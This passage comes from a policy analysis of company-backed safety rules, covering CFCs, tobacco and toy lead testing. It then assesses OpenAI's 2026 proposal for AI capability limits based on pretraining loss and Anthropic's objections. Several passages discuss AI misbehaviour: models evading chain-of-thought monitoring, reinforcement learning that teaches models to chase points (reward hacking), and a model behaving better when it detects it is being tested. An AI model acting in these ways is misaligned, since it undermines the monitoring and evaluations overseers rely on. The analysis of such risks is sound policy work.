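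Competitors' fears about market share are harder to confirm. By its parent company's figures, Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes in 2009 and slightly less than half in 2023. Marlboro alone had about 42 per cent in both years. Philip Morris's share did not grow under the law, but Marlboro's steady share is roughly what competitors had predicted. Nobody can know what share Marlboro would have had if competitors had been free to advertise and launch new brands.

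The menthol exemption mainly helped Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand and had opposed the law. In 2022, the FDA proposed banning menthol cigarettes, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

In 2016 the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes. Almost all of them were too new to qualify for the exemption for older brands, so their makers had to apply for permission to stay on the market. Cigarettes already on sale in early 2007 did not need permission, though they are probably much more harmful. An amendment could have required the FDA to review the old brands too, or made approval easier for products that expose users to fewer poisons.

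### Mattel and the toy-testing law

Mattel sought one favorable clause in a safety law that its own failures had helped bring about. In 2007, Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price had six recalls covering more than 2 million toys, and several dozen other companies also recalled products. Lead damages children's brains, and the recalls showed the public that it was getting into toys. Congress responded in August 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. The act set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and required companies of every size to have a third party test products for children aged 12 and under.

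The Act allows one exception to outside testing. A manufacturer's own laboratory can count as a third party if the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts that it is "firewalled", or protected from pressure by the rest of the company. CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* explains that such a laboratory must meet the standards for outside laboratories and some additional ones, and that the commission must approve it by order. Mattel "pushed hard" for this exception while Congress considered the bill, according to Claims Journal (2009).

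The commission approved seven Mattel laboratories in 2009, the first to qualify. In April 2010 it voted unanimously to add two more (Kerr, 2010, *Mattel can use own labs for safety tests*). By then it had recognised 11 firewalled laboratories, nine of them Mattel's, and nearly 250 independent ones, including some outside the United States, according to the trade magazine *In Compliance*.

Smaller companies were meanwhile struggling to pay for tests. Suppose testing one design costs $500, however many copies the company sells. A company that sells 500,000 dolls of one design pays a tenth of a cent per doll, while a carpenter who makes 100 wooden trains of one design pays $5 per train. Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, said in Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* that the exception also gave Mattel a competitive advantage,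 because it would save money while other companies had to pay for outside tests.

Mattel's advantage does not show that its tests were worse. The commission found that they would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory's, and Claims Journal reported that Mattel had recalled nothing over lead since 2007. But two years without a recall is fairly weak evidence, since any company would be careful after a scandal of that size. Mattel had also run its own laboratories for about 25 years, including when the toys with lead paint reached the shops. The exception was still in use in 2017, when the commission's staff recommended approving another Mattel-owned laboratory (DiMatteo, 2017, *Accreditation of a Conformity Assessment Body*).

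By the commission's count, toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 financial year to 34 in 2011, and recalls over lead fell from 19 to 4. The public probably became safer, but recalls are an imperfect measure because they cover only the dangers that somebody finds. Outside testing can't explain all of the improvement. Tests for lead paint were compulsory for most of that period, but the commission had postponed enforcement of most tests for lead in the material itself until the end of 2011. The new limits and the fear of another scandal presumably also helped.

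#### The relief of 2011

Congress amended the Act in August 2011, with only two House members voting against it. Companies with yearly sales of $1 million or less could register as small-batch manufacturers and skip some outside tests for any product with a yearly output of 7,500 units or fewer. Their toys still had to meet the same lead limits, and they still needed outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint, small parts that a child could choke on, and unsafe cots. Congress also applied the final lead limit of 100 parts per million only to newly made products, so shops could sell their existing stock.

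The amendment in effect carried out the amendment test on a real law, three years late. The carpenter's wooden trains had to be just as safe as before, but the carpenter no longer had to pay for some of the tests. The amendment left out mid-sized toymakers. A company with $2 million in sales was too big to register and almost certainly too small to run an accredited laboratory, so it kept paying for outside tests.

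### The three cases compared

| Rule and company | Private benefit | Independent evidence of danger | Public effect | What an amendment could have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987), DuPont | A market for dearer substitutes, higher CFC prices during the phase-out, and limits on European competitors | Good by 1987 and very strong by 1988 | Very large: countries have almost ended production and the ozone layer is recovering | The windfall, which Congress later taxed |
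| Tobacco law (2009), Philip Morris | Protection for established brands from advertising and new products | Overwhelming for decades | Probably positive, but hard to separate from taxes and e-cigarettes | The menthol exemption and the easier treatment of older cigarettes |
| Toy-testing law (2008), Mattel | Cheaper testing in its own laboratories | Strong: lead is a known poison, and the recalls were public | Fewer recalls over lead, but heavy costs for small makers | The burden on small makers, which Congress reduced in 2011 |

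In all three cases, legislators could confirm the danger without relying on the company's word. The company's motives therefore mattered much less than an AI company's motives do when its claims rest on private tests. DuPont's promise of substitutes within five years is the closest parallel to those claims, because governments had to rely partly on the word of a company that would profit if they believed it.

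The size of the private benefit was also a poor guide to the public effect. DuPont hoped to replace a barely profitable product with a lucrative one, and the treaty it supported has had the best results of the three. Mattel's gain from its laboratories was probably small by comparison, yet the law governing them put a heavy burden on small toymakers for three years. Legislators could have reduced that burden in 2008 without judging whether Mattel was sincere.

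Three chosen cases can't show how often self-interested proposals turn out well. These rules are well known, their results are fairly easy to find, and all of them passed, so they provide no evidence about proposals that legislators rejected. Even a random sample of three would prove little. If only 37 per cent of such rules turned out well, three good results would still happen about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Someone who instead chose Madison's milk rule, Arizona's melon boxes and the North Carolina dentists could conclude that rules which protect a business are nearly always bad. An estimate would need a list of every safety rule that a company with something to gain proposed in some period, including the failures, and people to judge each rule's effects without knowing who proposed it.

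## A full assessment of the capability limits proposed in 2026

The capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 are harder to assess with this procedure than the treaty and the two laws, because nobody has yet written them as a rule.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should base shared safety standards on this measure. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own curve. He praised the measure as a research tool but argued against relying on it alone to set a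 limit.

### The proposal as a rule

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He also wanted developers to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims, but he didn't specify the first limit or a starting date (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

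Altman and Brockman added that the limits should loosen as safety methods improve, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they also did not say what the level would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

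| Part of the rule | What OpenAI has specified | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that promise to | Any duty on developers that don't |
| Measure | Pretraining loss and "other measurements" | The other measurements, and a test that every company can take |
| Level | Nothing | The first limit |
| When the limit lifts | When monitoring and safeguards are good enough | The milestone, and who decides that someone has met it |
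| Enforcement | Nothing | An inspector and a penalty |
| Legal basis | Nothing binding | A statute, or permission for competitors to agree |

Altman suggested that talks about the measure could build on the White House Accord, under which the leading companies had promised to develop safety standards, but that accord is voluntary. Kaplan said each company could adopt the limits individually. That would reduce the antitrust risk, but no company could then hold another to its promise.

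In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that no model could break the rule as it stands. But the blanks don't show that OpenAI would reject a strict limit, so the level and its enforcement should be marked "cannot yet judge".

The baseline is a set of separate voluntary measures. For example, OpenAI paused in September, and Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. SB 53 does not limit what models can do.

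### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text. To test it, researchers use text it has never seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of showing a model "I really like" and looking up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", the word that actually came next. Researchers do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

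L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so loss and perplexity rank models in the same order.

The formula can also convert a loss back into a probability. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased one. The geometric average of the probabilities these models gave the correct token was therefore about 37, 47 and 48 per cent. Pachocki linked these seemingly small improvements to large changes in what the models could do, from fluent conversation to new results in mathematics.

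Anthropic's loss figures are on a different scale from OpenAI's. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 and 0.225 for Anthropic's best unreleased model in November 2026. If the scales were the same, the first Claude model would be a far better predictor than anything OpenAI has ever built.

Part of the problem is that OpenAI tested on code from its own codebase. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "chocolate" a probability of 25 per cent. One treats it as a single token and has a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and has an average loss of 0.69 per token. The second model's loss is half as large, although both predicted the word equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number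 of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, provided the test text is the same.

Even OpenAI's own curve may contain some of this distortion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, wrote that the curve may not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how OpenAI's models split text. He also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted that, but noted that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

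### Similar loss, different ability

After pretraining, developers train a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems such as writing a program, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Companies measure pretraining loss before this stage, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan showed how much this leaves out by comparing loss with the finished model's score. For the score, he used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one figure. Loss figures in this table are comparable only between models from the same company.

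| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Score of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

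This objection doesn't depend much on trusting Anthropic. OpenAI supplied the loss figures for its own models, and Epoch AI, which keeps the original index, found the same pattern. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in that period.

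The objection also predates the dispute. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that laws based on the scale of pretraining would weaken as companies found other ways to improve their models. He thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's 2026 figures contradict, but his warning about the laws still applies.

Pachocki, however, proposed a limit based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan quoted him fairly. They disagree about how much weight to give loss, and Kaplan's examples matter mainly because loss is the only measure for which OpenAI has given numbers.

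How a standard combines two measures can matter more than the measures themselves. Suppose a standard set limits at a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 140. If it stopped any model that reached either limit, it would stop GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 but allow GPT-4o. If it stopped only models that reached both, it would allow all four, because GPT-4.5's index score is below 140 and the other three have losses above 0.89.

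### Which companies a limit would stop first

GPT-4.5 and o3 came from the same company. If two competitors had made them, a limit on loss would stop the maker of GPT-4.5 but not the maker of o3, and a limit on the finished model's score would do the reverse.

| Kind of company | Under a limit on pretraining loss | Under a limit on tests of finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest in pretraining | Has to stop first | Can keep improving its base models and use them when the limit lifts |
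| Strongest in reinforcement learning | Can keep improving its products | Has to stop first |
| Catching up in both | Gains ground while the leaders wait | Gains ground while the leaders wait |
| Outside the agreement | Can overtake everyone | Can overtake everyone |

A cynic could say that OpenAI chose loss because its strength is reinforcement learning. Some evidence supports this. As Mowshowitz pointed out, OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its finished models improved enormously. But its pretraining has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

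The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI had fixed two years of trouble with pretraining and applied its accumulated research all at once. If so, OpenAI may still be behind a competitor that a loss limit could stop first, but if OpenAI has already taken the lead, the limit it proposed would stop it first. Nobody outside the companies can tell which one is ahead, because no one has published results for both on the same text.

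It is a little easier to say whom Kaplan's preferred measures would stop. On Anthropic's index, Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, its best unreleased model scored 186.3, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. A limit of 185 would therefore stop Anthropic but not affect OpenAI's released models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still running in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist similarly concluded from the public version of the index that OpenAI sped up in 2024, Anthropic sped up in late 2025, and Anthropic is now improving faster.

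Kaplan may have argued for a measure that would stop his own company first, which would make it hard to dismiss his argument as self-serving. But the evidence for this is shaky, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with their public ones, and had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. Anthropic would also gain influence if regulators adopted an index that it runs.

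#### Companies that are catching up

Most of the safety rules discussed so far impose a cost that large companies can bear more easily. A capability limit instead holds back the leaders. Suppose the limit were 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. A company at 0.80 that improved as fast as OpenAI recently has would reach the limit in about eight months. If the limit were still in force, the company would then have caught up with the leaders in pretraining.

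OpenAI has left open whether a limit would lift for every company at once or for each one separately. Pachocki tied the end of a limit to "our ability" to understand and monitor AI, which suggests that it would lift for everyone together. Altman and Brockman wrote of "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", which could mean that each company has to qualify separately. In that case, a company with a large safety team could qualify first and advance beyond the limit while a smaller one waited. Separate qualification would reward work on safety, but it could also restore the leaders' advantage.

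A loss limit has one clear advantage over the computing-power thresholds in existing law, because pretraining loss could show how capable a model is becoming even if its training stays below those thresholds. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A single larger model is enough to bring a developer under SB 53, but an efficient newcomer could build a dangerous model without ever training one that large.

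### Would the limits make anyone safer?

The best argument for limiting loss is that it could keep models within the range where monitoring still works. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki also argued that loss is harder to outgrow than ordinary tests, can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test, and is available before reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky.

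Kaplan accepted much of the evidence about monitoring, and said that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its chain of thought on request better than earlier models. He answered that the AI systems developers use as monitors will also improve. That may be true, but even a better monitor has less to read if a model reasons without writing it out.

#### Where to put the limit

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If loss keeps falling at the recent rate, successors to its unreleased model would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after November and 0.68 about four months after November. A standard that took a year to negotiate would come too late to set a first limit in that range.

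The forecast is OpenAI's own testimony and a weak basis for a rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The capability indices show no equivalent to Cotra and Denain's sevenfold acceleration, so a given fall in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR suggested models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which could explain the mismatch. METR offered this as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

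Altman and Brockman's larger aim is to limit how far AI exceeds people. Regulators would have to measure this by comparing finished models with people at particular kinds of work, because a loss of 0.70 does not show whether a model is twice or ten times as good as a scientist.

#### What companies would do instead

Kaplan's second objection was that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Developers usually shrink the adjustments they make to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. A company near the limit could skip some of that, report a higher loss, and recover the lost ability during reinforcement learning. Customers would not object, because they don't choose models by their loss. Making a finished model look weaker, by contrast, would mean selling a worse product or lying.

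The argument about loss is sound, and researchers could test it by training small models both ways. But Kaplan was too confident about finished models. An unreleased model has no customers to disappoint, and a company could have it tested with weaker settings than its own researchers use. His comparison of Claude with OpenAI's models shows how much the choice of settings can change a model's measured capability.

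His third objection was that a cap on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. Some recent incidents involved faulty tasks of this kind. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, identified the same risk and added, citing Kaplan's post, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

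Kaplan's main new evidence was an automated audit of four Claude models that had gone through later training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the underlying model grew stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested and may have behaved better as a result. Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and the result suits a company that wants to keep pretraining larger models.

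The value of a limit on loss alone depends heavily on how far companies would switch to reinforcement learning. Suppose the limit cost the public $20 billion a year in delayed medicines and other products, and the disaster it guards against would do $5 trillion of harm. By the earlier break-even formula, the limit would have to cut the yearly risk by 0.4 percentage points. If slower pretraining cut the risk by 0.6 points and heavier reinforcement learning added back 0.1, the limit would be worth having. If reinforcement learning added back 0.3 points, the limit would not be worth having, and if it added back more than 0.6, the limit would make people less safe. These numbers are invented, and neither company has published real ones.

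### What the companies gave up by publishing

Pachocki wrote that publishing gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and companies normally keep these figures secret. But publishing them probably helped competitors only a little, because a competitor that learns OpenAI's loss still doesn't know how OpenAI achieved it. It also advertised a strong recovery in pretraining. A company that cared only about its reputation might have published the figures too, so the disclosure is fairly weak evidence of sincerity.

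Anthropic had less to lose by publishing once OpenAI had gone first and Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and Google to follow, because silence had become more awkward. Nathan Calvin of Encode suspected, without inside knowledge, that the evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's report a month earlier included equivalent figures. If he was right, Anthropic should explain why they were too sensitive to publish in November but not in December.

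The two curves are still useful, whatever the companies' motives were. If the figures are accurate, pretraining is improving quickly at both companies, and each has an unreleased model with a lower loss than any model it sells. A limit that applied only to released models would therefore miss the ones most likely to speed up AI research. But the companies measured their own models, and a reported loss of 0.732 doesn't prove that a loss of 0.70 is dangerous.

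Amodei's six-week delay, if it happens, would be better evidence of sincerity than either curve. It would also partly answer Judd Legum's complaint that Anthropic was not reining itself in. But Anthropic will give up less by delaying if it already has a lead, and by Kaplan's own argument the delay will do little for safety if the company uses it for heavier reinforcement learning. Amodei said the company would use the time for alignment research and for protecting its models from theft, and an outside evaluator working inside the company could confirm whether it did.

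OpenAI could send a clearer signal than it has so far by naming a limit on its own scale and promising to stop there, even if only for a fixed period, before anyone else agreed. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but without a number, nobody can tell when that promise would require them to do anything.

### The verdict

Developers and governments should use pretraining loss as an early warning, but they should not adopt a limit based on loss alone. They should also start work on a common standard. They can't yet decide whether to adopt OpenAI's limits, because those limits lack a defined level, a test and an enforcer.

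Several findings hold regardless of OpenAI's and Anthropic's motives. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as GPT-4o and o3 show. The published figures aren't enough to rank the two companies. A limit on loss and a limit on finished models would stop different companies first, so each company may have a commercial reason to prefer one measure. The evidence doesn't show that either acted on that reason. Either kind of limit would help companies that are catching up, at least until they reached it.

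Other parts depend on trust. OpenAI's forecast about a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 rests on its own judgement, and Kaplan's claim that stronger pretraining makes models better behaved rests on Anthropic's tests. Above all, a voluntary limit that companies measure for themselves works only if they are honest even when the result would require them to stop.

Five amendments would make the limits depend much less on good faith:

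| Amendment | What it would fix |
|---|---|
| An independent body measures every company's loss on the same secret text, per character | Figures that nobody can compare, and OpenAI's control of the test |
| The same body finishes part of the pretraining on standard settings before it measures | Companies that make their loss look worse |
| A model has to stop if it reaches either the loss limit or a limit on the finished model | A switch to heavier reinforcement learning |
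| The limits cover unreleased models, tested with the best settings their developer uses | Powerful models that a company keeps for its own research |
| The standard names the milestone, who judges it and the penalty for a breach | Limits that lift whenever a company says it is ready |

The third amendment would probably have the biggest downside, because it could delay safe models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests useful additions to the standard: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measurements would help show whether a limit was slowing the research that worries both companies.

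The case for a loss limit would become much stronger if independent tests at several companies found that monitoring fails at about the same loss. It would weaken if companies held to a fixed loss kept making their models more capable through reinforcement learning at the usual pace, or if those models behaved worse. A shared test might show that a limit would stop all of OpenAI's competitors and leave OpenAI free to continue. That would be a good reason to change the level or add another measure, but it would not change the strength of the evidence about monitoring.
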